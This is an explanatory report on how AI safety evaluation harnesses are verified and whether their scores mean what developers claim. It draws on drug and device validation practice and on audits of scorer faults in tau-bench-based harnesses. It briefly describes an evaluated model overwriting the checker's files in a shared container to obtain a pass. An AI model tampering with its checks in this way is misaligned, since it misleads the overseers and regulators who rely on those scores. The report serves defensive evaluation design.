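# Software verification and measurement validity in AI safety evaluations

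## From a test run to a safety claim

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. A developer, a government institute or an outside assessor runs the evaluation. A program gives the model a set of tasks, runs the commands the model writes, decides whether each attempt succeeded and stores the result. The developer then draws a conclusion about safety from the scores. A safety submission is the set of results and arguments that the developer gives to a regulator, an auditor or the public to try to show that the model is acceptably safe.

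Such a submission rests on two claims. The software claim is that the test program did what its specification requires, where the specification is a written statement of the tasks, settings and scoring rule. The measurement claim is that the specified test shows whether the model has the dangerous capability or tendency in question. A reader can accept one claim and doubt the other. The evidence for each also comes from a different field. Programmers know how to check a program against a specification, while measurement theory deals with what a test score means.

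By late 2026 governments were asking for evidence of this sort. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in regulation. Methods for producing such evidence are less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that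 many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

### The parts of an evaluation harness

Testers call the program an evaluation harness. The name comes from ordinary software testing, where a test harness, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes it, is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code in a controlled and observable way. An evaluation harness does this with an AI model in place of the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for building harnesses, is typical in its parts:

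- The tasks each pair an input, usually a written prompt, with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading.
- The model settings and tools fix the conditions of the attempt: the model version, the opening instructions, how much reasoning the model may do, whether it has a command line or a web browser, and when it must stop.
- The test environment is the computer on which the model's commands run. Evaluators try to wall it off from other machines and call it a sandbox.
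- The scorer, which software testers would call the test oracle, decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may look for a string of text, inspect the state of the test environment or ask a language model for a judgement.
- The log records what happened.

A test result can depend on what the scorer checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. A scorer that reads only this message will record a success even if a check of the airline's database would find no reservation.

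The log matters because it is all an outsider can examine afterwards. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep every input, output and interaction with the environment, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all the settings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds the grader's input, rubric and decision to this list.

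When the model has to take actions as well as answer, part of the harness runs in a loop, which many writers call an agent harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides this loop into three procedures. One assembles the model's input, another executes its actions and updates the environment, and the third decides when to stop. The scorer then assigns the entire attempt a number between 0 and 1. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the loop and the model together, so a poorly designed loop can lower the score just as a weak model can.

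The International Network also distinguishes the evaluation protocol (the full set of procedures for choosing items, prompting the model and scoring its output) from the evaluation code that implements it. The protocol serves as the specification, and verification means checking that the code conforms to it.

### One attempt, from prompt to score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a small capture-the-flag cyberattack test. The player must find a secret string, called the flag, hidden on a machine. The model can use a Linux command line and Python inside an isolated container, and it can submit up to three answers within a limit of 30 messages.

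The harness copies the challenge files into the container and sends the model instructions that include the flag's format. The model replies with a command to list the files, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model finds an encoded file, writes a few lines of Python to decode it, reads the result and submits a string. The scorer checks whether the target flag appears in the submission. If it does, the log records a success. If not, the model can continue until it runs out of submissions or messages.

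Each run is scored yes or no, and a no has many possible causes. The model may have lacked the skill, refused the task, run out of messages while on the right track, hit a broken container, or found the flag but submitted it in a form the scorer rejected. The score is the same in every case, so a reader needs the rest of the log to tell the causes apart.

### A hypothetical report: 4 of 40

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs its new model once on each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, under the limits just described. The harness records 4 successes, below the danger threshold of 20 that the developer set before the test. The developer reports the result to a regulator and concludes that the model could not materially help an attacker.

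A threshold is the level at which the developer would no longer treat the model as harmless. Developers first define it by what people could do with the model's help. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model could raise a technically literate amateur to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. To turn this into a score, evaluators need to know how apprentices perform on the same tasks without the model, ideally from an experiment. In the hypothetical case, suppose apprentices solved 20 tasks with only a search engine.

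Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 4 and 20. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task, independent of the others, would score 4 or lower about once in ten million runs. If the developer's conclusion is wrong, the error is almost certainly in the harness, the test design or the reasoning drawn from the score.

The conclusion is about capability, meaning what a model can do when someone uses it as effectively as possible. Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance with better prompts, more tools, more computing power and sometimes extra training, and they call this elicitation. Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances without being told to. Evaluators might test it by giving the model a routine server maintenance job, leaving another user's password in a file and recording whether the model uses it. The 40 capture-the-flag tasks provide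 very little evidence about propensity because the model is told to look for the secret in every one.

The distinction affects which safety arguments a developer can make. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an inability argument (the system lacks the ability to cause the harm) from a control argument (it has the ability, but controls prevent the harm) and a trustworthiness argument (it has the ability, but people can trust it not to cause the harm). The 4-of-40 report is a small inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a fuller one, which breaks the overall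 claim into several capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. A trustworthiness argument would need evidence about propensity.

Barrett and colleagues also note that the top claim in a safety case is usually a plain yes or no, which leaves open how much confidence it deserves. In the hypothetical report, that confidence depends on every step between the log and the claim about attackers.

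### The chain from log to conclusion

Goemans and colleagues set out an inability argument from the top down. They start with the objective (no unacceptable cyber risk), then move to risk models that state who attacks what and how, proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, and finally test results. The hypothetical developer works in the opposite direction, from test results to the objective.

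| Step | What has to be true | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log holds 40 results, and 4 of them are successes. | The record itself |
| 2 | The harness gave the model the specified tasks, tools and limits, and scored every attempt by the specified rule. | Software claim |
| 3 | Those tools and limits drew out the performance that an attacker could get from the model. | Measurement claim |
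| 4 | Performance on the 40 tasks is a good guide to performance in the real attacks of concern. | Measurement claim |
| 5 | A score of 20 corresponds to the level of skill at which the model becomes dangerous. | Measurement claim |
| 6 | The attacks that the developer considered cover the ways in which the model could materially help an attacker. | Risk analysis, outside both claims |

If the harness ran as specified, the developer has established only that this model, under these conditions, solved 4 of these 40 tasks. To draw a conclusion about dangerous capability from that result, the developer needs the assumptions about elicitation, tasks and threshold. The assumption in the last row extends the argument from one capability to attackers in general. A mistake there would invalidate the safety claim even if the harness and the test were both faultless. For instance, the developer might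 have considered only break-ins and overlooked the model's ability to write fraudulent emails.

Goemans and colleagues propose a template that combines the second and third rows in a single claim, covering both freedom from errors in the evaluation and full elicitation of the model's capabilities. The two are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. A code review can uncover a faulty scorer, but other evidence is needed to show whether a real attacker would let the model work for longer than 30 messages.

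### How each claim can fail alone

Two hypothetical failures of the 4-of-40 test show the difference between the software claim and the measurement claim. In the first, the specification counts a task as solved if any of the model's three submissions contains the flag, but a programming mistake makes the code check only the first submission. The model finds 23 flags, 4 on the first try and 19 on the second or third, and the harness records 4 successes. Suppose that the tasks resemble real attacks, the tools are adequate and 20 is the right threshold. The measurement claim is true, because it concerns the test described in the specification, which would have returned 23. The software claim is false because the code does not implement that test. The regulator therefore receives a reassuring score for a model that is over the threshold, although anyone who compared the submissions in the log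 with the list of flags would quickly find the error.

In the second failure, the code is correct. An outside reviewer checks the harness against the specification line by line, recounts the successes and also gets 4. But the developer chose the limit of 30 messages to save money, and most of the tasks take more than that. Given 300 messages, the same model solves 26 of the 40 tasks, and an attacker who wanted the result would pay for the extra messages. The software claim is therefore true, but the measurement claim is false. Checking the code further against the specification would not help, because the limit is part of the specification.

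### What "validated" can mean

The regulator would read the same report in both cases, and in both the developer might add in good faith that it had validated its evaluation. Software engineers and test theorists would understand "validated" differently. In industries such as medical devices, engineers call software validated when there is documented evidence that it is fit for its intended use. A test theorist asks what the score means. Keller and colleagues use the term construct validity for whether a procedure "accurately measures the intended concept or characteristic". A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as the ability to carry out a network attack.

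AI evaluators use "validation" more loosely than either group. The International Network's guide uses "validation" or "validated" for choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, for comparing an automated grader with human judgements, and for the larger trial runs before the final one. An example in the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial loads part of a dataset named "validation", a machine-learning term for data held back from training that implies nothing about the quality of the test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition of a safety case that requires the case to be "valid", where the word describes an argument.

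A regulator should therefore ask a developer which kind of validation it means. Software validation, as regulators use the term, is documented evidence that software is fit for its intended use. Measurement validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score. The developer that stopped every attempt at 30 messages could show that its harness met the specification in every detail, but its score of 4 would still have very little measurement validity as a sign that the model was harmless.

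## What software validation establishes in drug and device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required software validation from medical device makers since June 1997. The requirement covers both the software inside a device and the software a factory uses to make, test and accept its products. An AI evaluation harness falls outside these rules, but it does much the same job as the factory's test software, because someone will base a release decision on its results. An AI developer could use the device makers' procedure to support the software claim.

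### The definitions and the current rules

The standard definitions come from FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Software verification "provides objective evidence" that the "design outputs of a particular phase" of development "meet all of the specified requirements for that phase". Software validation means examining the software and producing objective evidence that its specifications match "user needs and intended uses" and that it can meet its requirements every time.

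Under these definitions, verification happens at every stage of development. A programmer checks the design against the requirements and later the code against the design, and each check supports the final conclusion that the software is fit for use. Methods of verification include testing, code inspections, document reviews and other analyses. FDA acknowledges that a developer "cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It describes software validation largely as building a "level of confidence", which should be higher where a failure could do more harm. It warns that many textbooks and journal articles use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably.

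European drug factories follow a separate text on computer systems, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). Regulators are now revising it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national medicines inspectorates align their standards. Consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). Paris reported in *European GMP Regulations* (2026) that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments by April 2026. In *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) set a target of sending the final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. PIC/S announced several other revised texts between January and 12 November 2026, but not this one, so the 2011 annex appears to still be in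 force. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is nevertheless useful here because it sets out the procedure in detail.

### The procedure, applied to the 4-of-40 harness

A company starts validation by stating what the software is for. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends doing this separately for each feature when a program does several jobs. In its spreadsheet example, if a factory only enters temperature readings from a curing process, the supplier's own checks and a correct installation may be enough. If the factory writes a formula that uses those readings to monitor whether the process is performing properly, the formula may need its own validation.

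For the 4-of-40 harness, the developer would write a short statement of intended use at this step, such as "to give 40 specified tasks to a specified model under fixed limits, score each attempt by the flag rule and record the results". The developer could instead write a more ambitious one, such as "to determine whether the model could materially help an attacker".

The company then writes a requirements specification. Under the draft Annex 11, this must describe everything the company relies on the system to do, and the company must keep it up to date. For the harness, the specification would list the 40 tasks and their file versions, the model version and settings, the tools, the limits of 30 messages and three submissions, the scoring rule, the isolation of the test environment and the contents of the log. A developer that builds its harness on a framework such as Inspect would also have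 to record its own configuration. Both FDA and PIC/S hold a company that uses purchased software responsible for showing that the software suits the company's purpose, regardless of what the supplier has tested.

Next, the company links each requirement to at least one test. The document is a traceability matrix, and part of the one for the harness might look like this:

| Requirement | Test | Expected result |
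|---|---|---|
| The harness gives the model each of the 40 tasks once. | Run the full set and list the task names in the log. | 40 different names |
| A task counts as solved if any of three submissions contains the flag. | Submit the flag first, second, third and not at all. | Solved, solved, solved, not solved |
| An attempt ends at 30 messages. | Keep sending messages without submitting an answer. | The attempt ends after message 30 |
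| The test environment cannot reach other machines. | Try to connect to an outside address. | The connection fails |
| The log holds every message and submission. | Compare the log with a separate copy of the exchange. | The two are identical |

A requirement without a test leaves an empty cell in the matrix, which makes the gap visible. Under the draft annex, a test that does not trace back to any requirement or specification does not count towards software validation.

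Companies often run the tests in three stages, called installation, operational and performance qualification. The names come from factory equipment, and FDA defined them in its 1987 guideline on process validation and its 1995 software glossary. In 2002 FDA accepted the three stages as one legitimate way to organise the work at the user's site, but otherwise avoided the terms because many software professionals did not know them.

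Installation qualification shows that the system is the one the company specified and is set up correctly. An engineer would compare the code version, task files, containers and settings on the test machine with the specification and sign an installation report. This comparison would catch a machine that still had last month's task files. The draft annex puts installation qualification before any other test.

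Operational qualification shows that each function works throughout its permitted range, including at the limits. The engineer would run the tests in the matrix with a scripted player, a program that sends fixed messages in place of the AI model, so the correct result is known in advance. The operational report would list the expected and actual result of each test. The faulty harness that checked only the first submission would fail on the second row of the matrix.

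Performance qualification shows that the whole system does its job repeatedly under normal working conditions. The scripted player could enter a stored solution to every task in three separate runs, and the harness should score each run 40 out of 40. A player that submitted only wrong answers should score 0. However, the harness could pass both tests even if the limit of 30 messages were far too low for a real attempt, because a stored solution may need only five or six commands.

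The company then records the evidence in a software validation report. FDA recommends that the report include the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests, any problems and how the company resolved them, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable for its intended use, and who did the testing and when. The record in FDA's worked example takes up less than a page. In it, a tester tries out a spreadsheet, finds that typing text into a number field produces an error, adds a rule to prevent it, and repeats the test. FDA also prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots, which would suit a harness that already logs everything it does.

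Approval applies only to the version the company tested. FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those 242, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. FDA therefore expects the company to work out how even a small change could affect the rest of the system, and to repeat the tests for the parts at risk. The draft annex extends this control to changes in configuration, hardware and operating systems.

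The document at this stage is a change record. If the developer updated Python in the container, the record would name the change, the person who approved it and the tests that the engineer repeated. A new version of the AI model is a change to the thing under test rather than to the harness, but the harness could still need some retesting because the new model might format its answers in a way the scorer has not handled before.

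FDA also asks for independent review where possible, especially for higher-risk uses. The reviewers can be an outside firm or employees who know the field but did not work on the design.

### Matching the effort to the risk

FDA issued its guidance on computer software assurance on 3 February 2026, replacing the section on production and quality software in the 2002 guidance. Its recommendations are not binding. Manufacturers had asked for a more flexible approach, and the main change is that FDA now wants them to concentrate their testing on features whose failure could hurt someone.

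A company first lists the ways a feature could foreseeably fail, including unlikely ones. FDA gives a power cut as an example. The company then asks whether the failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the feature has a "high process risk", and the amount of evidence should match the harm the device could do to a patient or user. If not, the evidence only has to match the risk to the production process.

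In two of FDA's examples, software automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The examples differ only in who checks the materials before use. If a qualified person does, that person should catch a wrong delivery, and the company rates the risk as intermediate. If the software does, the company rates the risk as high. FDA's general examples of high process risk include software that decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review.

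By analogy, the scorer in the 4-of-40 harness would belong in the high-risk group if its results went straight into a safety submission. A feature that only draws charts from the results would not, as long as someone checked the charts against the log. For high-risk features, FDA suggests using more scripted tests, with written steps and expected results. It also recognises that unscripted testing sometimes works better. In error guessing, one unscripted method, testers use their knowledge of past failures to try to break the software. A tester who knows that scorers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its formatting would submit the flag with a stray space or in capitals.

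Human review is less reassuring when another AI model does the scoring. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a tool that classified manufacturing incidents by risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. Only a review of several months of results showed that the tool always rated incidents from one site as medium or low, because its training had not included that site. The draft Annex 22, a companion to the revised Annex 11, would exclude large language models from critical uses in drug manufacturing, although Paris reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban. A developer that relied on human reviewers to catch a model grader's mistakes would need evidence that the reviewers catch them.

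### Whether "intended use" already covers the measurement claim

Under the 2002 definition, a critic has good grounds to reject the distinction between the software claim and the measurement claim. Software validation has to show that specifications conform to "user needs and intended uses". The users of the 4-of-40 harness need to know whether the model could help an attacker. A specification that stops every attempt too early does not meet that need, so the harness would fail software validation. On this reading, software validation already includes checking whether the test measures the right thing.

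The critic is right that software validation, as FDA defines it, goes further than checking code against a specification. FDA also wants companies to consider whether the requirements themselves are correct and complete, and it describes testing under simulated or real conditions of use as a typical part of validating a finished device.

According to FDA, a documented requirements specification "represents the user's needs and intended uses", and a primary goal of software validation is to show that the software complies with those requirements. If the developer has written the need down wrongly, the software can comply with the document and still fail the user. FDA asks companies to look for such mistakes, but finding them takes knowledge of the subject as well as of the software. FDA also warns against confusing software validation with other requirements, such as process validation, which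 concerns the manufacturing process.

In footnote 7 of the 2026 guidance, FDA states that the intended use of production software differs from the intended use of the device. In the curing example, the spreadsheet formula is intended to calculate statistics about time and temperature, while the device is intended for some use in treating patients. Software validation can show that the formula is right without showing that the device works. Similarly, the harness's intended use could be to administer and score 40 tasks, with the decision to release the model left to a separate argument.

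The footnote only partly supports the distinction. It separates the software from the product but leaves out the step in between, where someone has to establish that time and temperature are the right things to monitor in the curing process, or that results on the 40 tasks are evidence about real attacks. The critic could also point out that a harness's only purpose is to measure something, so its intended use must be to measure that thing properly.

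Suppose the developer accepts the criticism and adds the requirement "The harness shall measure cyberattack capability" to the specification. The engineer has to link this requirement to a test with an expected result. She can confirm that the harness accepts a correct flag, rejects a wrong one, stops on time and keeps a complete log. But a harness that gave the model 40 crossword puzzles, with the expected answers changed to match, could pass the same tests, so passing them does not show that the harness measures cyberattack capability.

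To confirm the requirement, she would need people or models whose ability to attack networks she already knew from another source. She could then check whether the harness gave higher scores to the more capable ones. Software tests alone cannot replace this experiment, because it tests attackers and tasks, and the same code could pass or fail it.

FDA's definition does not rule out counting such an experiment as part of software validation. But the term would then cover two kinds of evidence, and a developer could supply one without the other. A regulator reading a software validation report should therefore start with the statement of intended use. If the developer wrote that the harness administers and scores 40 tasks, the report supports only the software claim. If the developer wrote that it determines whether the model could help an attacker, the regulator should ask for the experiment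 and not accept functional tests instead.

### What drug laboratories add to checked software

Drug laboratories also treat working software as only part of the evidence for a measurement. To check whether a tablet labeled "100 mg" contains that much of the drug, an analyst dissolves it and passes the solution through a liquid chromatograph, which separates the ingredients. A detector produces a peak for each ingredient, and software converts the area of the drug's peak into an amount.

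The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, describes four layers of evidence for such a result in the 2017 version of its advisory chapter 1058, *Analytical Instrument Qualification*. USP has since proposed a draft revision that adds systems to the title, so a laboratory that cites the chapter should state which version it followed.

In the bottom layer, instrument qualification, the laboratory shows that the pump delivers the correct flow, the detector responds properly and the software calculates areas correctly, using the same installation, operational and performance stages as above. An instrument that passes all these stages can still give a wrong result. If the drug has partly broken down and the breakdown product leaves the instrument at the same time as the drug, the two form a single peak. The software will measure the area of that peak correctly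 but report too much drug.

The next layer, validation of the analytical procedure, deals with this problem. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry associations, adopted the main guideline, *Validation of Analytical Procedures*, or Q2(R2), in 2023. The aim is to show that the chemical method, too, is fit for its intended purpose. The laboratory tests specificity (whether the procedure can tell the drug from other substances), accuracy (how close the results are to a known or accepted value) and precision (how much repeated results vary). It also establishes the range of concentrations over which the procedure works. To check accuracy, an analyst might add known amounts of the drug, equivalent to 80, 100 and 120 mg, to the tablet's inactive ingredients and see how much the procedure recovers.

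USP's other two layers apply at the time of the analysis. In a system suitability test, the analyst runs the same standard solution several times and checks that the peaks agree within a set limit and that neighbouring peaks are far enough apart. This shows that the instrument and the procedure are working together that day. The analyst also runs quality control samples, whose content is known, alongside the samples being tested. If a control sample that should read 100 mg reads 92 mg, the laboratory investigates before it relies on the other results.

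Most of these checks need a substance whose composition the analyst can trust. A certified reference standard comes with a certificate that gives the value of a property, such as purity, and the uncertainty of that value. It also documents traceability, meaning an unbroken series of comparisons that links the value to a recognised reference such as the kilogram. In the tablet test the calculation is:

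amount in tablet = (area of tablet peak ÷ area of standard peak) × weight of standard × purity of standard

If the analyst dissolves 100 mg of a 99.5% pure standard in the same volume of liquid as the tablet, and the tablet's peak is 95% as large as the standard's, the tablet contains about 94.5 mg of the drug. If the standard were actually 90% pure, the correct figure would be 85.5 mg. Inspecting the software would not reveal this error, because it is in the purity value the analyst entered.

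The reference standard therefore gives the laboratory a known answer that does not depend on its own instrument or software. The scripted player provides a similar check on the harness, but only on its scoring, because the engineer knows that a stored solution should count as a success. She has no certified sample of "cyberattack capability" to put through the test, so a safety submission would need a substitute.

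### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Even an accurate measurement of the intended property can lead to the wrong decision. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide reduced these beats, and many doctors inferred that the drugs would also save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the inference. The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, and gave them a drug while recording their heartbeat. They counted the arrhythmia as suppressed if premature beats fell by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. They then randomly assigned patients whose arrhythmia a drug could suppress to continue the drug or take a placebo, so the treatment had already worked for all of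 these patients by the measure doctors had been using.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

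More careful checking of the heart monitors or their software would not have prevented this mistake. The recordings showed a real reduction in premature beats, but this did not mean that patients were safer. Only a randomised comparison that counted deaths revealed this. The doctors at least had good evidence that premature beats were associated with sudden death. The developer who reports 4 out of 40 has not yet shown any such association between its task scores and real attacks.

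## Checking that a harness follows its specification

Before a regulator asks whether a score of 4 out of 40 is evidence about real attacks, someone has to confirm that 4 is the correct score. Most of that work concerns the scorer. Engineers usually find faults in a program by comparing its output with the expected result. In an evaluation harness, the scorer makes this comparison, so running the harness doesn't test the scorer itself.

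A faulty scorer can also produce results that look normal. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results on two public leaderboards from their published records and found four errors, all of which had produced believable numbers. For instance, when a grader skipped an attempt, the harness stored a zero, the same score it would give a model that had failed. Liu thinks a review of any single component would probably have missed these errors, because they arose at the interfaces between programs written by different people.

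### Four ways to check a scorer

The simplest check is a known-answer control, in which the engineer gives the scorer an attempt whose correct result she already knows, as with the scripted player that enters stored solutions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes shared infrastructure for running agent benchmarks, reports that in several benchmarks the published reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests, usually because the software environment had changed since release. Known-answer controls can miss tampering, though. If the model and the checking program share a container, the model could overwrite the checker's files to get a pass, and running a stored solution would not reveal this weakness.

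A state invariant is a condition that must hold for every task. For example, scoring an attempt should not change it, so scoring it twice should give the same verdict. An engineer can test this without knowing the right answer.

Fault injection means breaking the scorer on purpose to find out whether the other checks on the harness detect the fault. If a developer makes the scorer accept every submission and all the other checks still pass, the checks are inadequate.

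Finally, she can replay a finished attempt by rerunning the model's recorded actions in a clean environment and scoring the outcome again. This doesn't require the model, and it can both detect and correct errors in old scores.

### Chen's audit of a harness built on τ-bench

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) applies all four methods to a harness built on τ-bench. This benchmark tests whether an AI agent can serve customers, for example by changing an order in a shop's database, while another language model plays the customer. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the same state as a reference solution would and include certain text in its replies. The audit is a single-author preprint, but Chen has released the records and code needed to recompute its figures.

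The fault was in the way the scorer worked out the correct final state:

1. The agent finishes, and the scorer takes a digital fingerprint of the database.
2. The scorer resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it and takes a second fingerprint.
3. It compares the two fingerprints and returns a verdict, which is correct.
4. It leaves the reference solution in the database and never restores the agent's version.

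τ-bench's own runner uses the verdict from step 3 and does not read the database again, so the fault does not affect its scores. Chen's harness scored each attempt separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, and the scorer was comparing the reference solution with itself. In a minimal test, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye received a pass for the database. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the second reading to the new harness. No document said who could read the database or when, so a line-by-line comparison with the specification might not have exposed the problem.

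The audit covered 4,320 attempts. Four agents each tried 30 retail tasks three times for every combination of two languages and six models playing the customer. Chen could not rerun the attempts under the same conditions because the provider offered no fixed model versions, so Chen replayed the recorded actions. The harness had recorded 4,194 database passes, but the replay gave 2,883. Overall success, which also depends on the text of the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

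There is good evidence that the replay was accurate. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals character for character. The replay also exactly reproduced the original results of 137 attempts that had run out of steps before reaching the faulty code.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 → 1 |
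| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 → 4 |

The change in first place is uncertain because both leads are within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led by 0.28 percentage points in the recorded scores, and Qwen3.7-Plus led Qwen3.8-Max by 1.2 points after Chen corrected them. It is more certain that both Qwen models did better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the corrected scores. The fault inflated some agents' scores more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would not have corrected the ranking.

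### How well Chen's checks detect faults

Chen's method has eight checks, consisting of five invariants and three known-answer controls:

| Type | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Invariant | Scoring an attempt does not change the database. |
| Invariant | Scoring it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state. |
| Invariant | The verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores attempts. |
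| Invariant | If the scorer hits an error partway through, it restores the database and reports the error. |
| Invariant | After the session ends, the environment still holds what the agent left, with no added actions. |
| Control | An attempt that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails. |
| Control | The reference solution passes. |
| Control | An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer passes. |

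Chen tested the checks by injecting seven classes of defect into scorers. Some scorers never restored the database, restored it only when no error occurred, or did not restore the list of actions. Others gave verdicts that depended on scoring order, passed everything, ignored the database, or rejected answers over trivial differences in form. Chen wrote 21 variants of these defects and ran them on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain.

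That made 63 combinations of variant and target. In six of them, Chen's probes found no difference in behavior between the broken scorer and the original. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarm on the repaired scorer. The attempt that accomplishes nothing exposed 15 combinations that no other check caught.

All three misses came from the same variant, a scorer that suppressed its own internal errors. The error-handling check therefore received no errors and recorded the case as "not applicable". A summary by defect class would have reported all seven classes as detected and omitted these misses.

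The checks detected 54 of the 57 faults that Chen devised and wrote, but this rate does not measure how many unknown faults the checks would find. The retail and airline targets share the same scoring code, so they are not independent tests of the method.

Chen then tried the method on a second, independently built benchmark and could not make it work. A known-answer control requires the final state that a correct solution would produce. The second benchmark creates that state only during its own runs, and Chen could not reconstruct it from the logs. A developer who wants this check has to plan for it by recording actions in a form that another program can repeat and by making the correct final state available.

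The record of the agent's actions also has to exclude actions taken by the scorer. Liu examined 2,334 airline records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that uses τ-bench. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included actions the scorer took while running the reference solution. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete reference solution. On tasks with at least two such actions, replaying the records as stored reproduced the original score 70% of the time. Removing the scorer's actions first raised this to 92%.

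### BenchGuard and mismatches between documents

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for faults by reading the task materials, whereas Chen's checks run the scorer. BenchGuard prompts a language model to find inconsistencies between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings. In one faulty task it found, the instructions asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script looked for drug names, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed.

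Tu and colleagues sort mismatches into four categories with 14 subcategories. The last two columns count the known issues in the two benchmarks they used to test the tool:

| Category | Typical faults | ScienceAgentBench | BIXBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution (3 subcategories) | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | 4 | 3 |
| Scoring (5) | Script checks something else, rejects valid answers, or uses the wrong tolerance | 1 | 0 |
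| Instructions (3) | Missing information, contradictions, impossible requests | 7 | 21 |
| Environment (3) | Missing packages, wrong file paths, too few resources | 0 | 0 |

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the tool helped find 12 defects that several rounds of expert review had missed, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all 12. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a fairer estimate of the detection rate because outside experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks examined. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five language models together identified 20 of them exactly (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

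A person still has to review the tool's findings. The five models produced 383 findings on BIXBench, including many duplicates. Of the 272 that matched no known issue, only 24 looked like strong inconsistencies, and these involved problems in five tasks. The tool attaches a confidence score to each finding, but Tu and colleagues warn that these scores are not calibrated probabilities.

Only one of the 36 known issues was in a scoring script. That number is low partly because the BIXBench experts revised only questions and answers, and BenchGuard classifies doubtful cases as instruction problems. Even so, most of the issues are flaws in the specification. BenchGuard would probably have missed the fault in Chen's harness, which appeared only when two programs read the same database in a particular order. Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool-use benchmarks, such as τ-bench, for future work.

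When ScienceAgentBench's developers repaired the tasks, four of five reported scores rose by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points, and one fell by 1.9.

### Faults that make a model look safe

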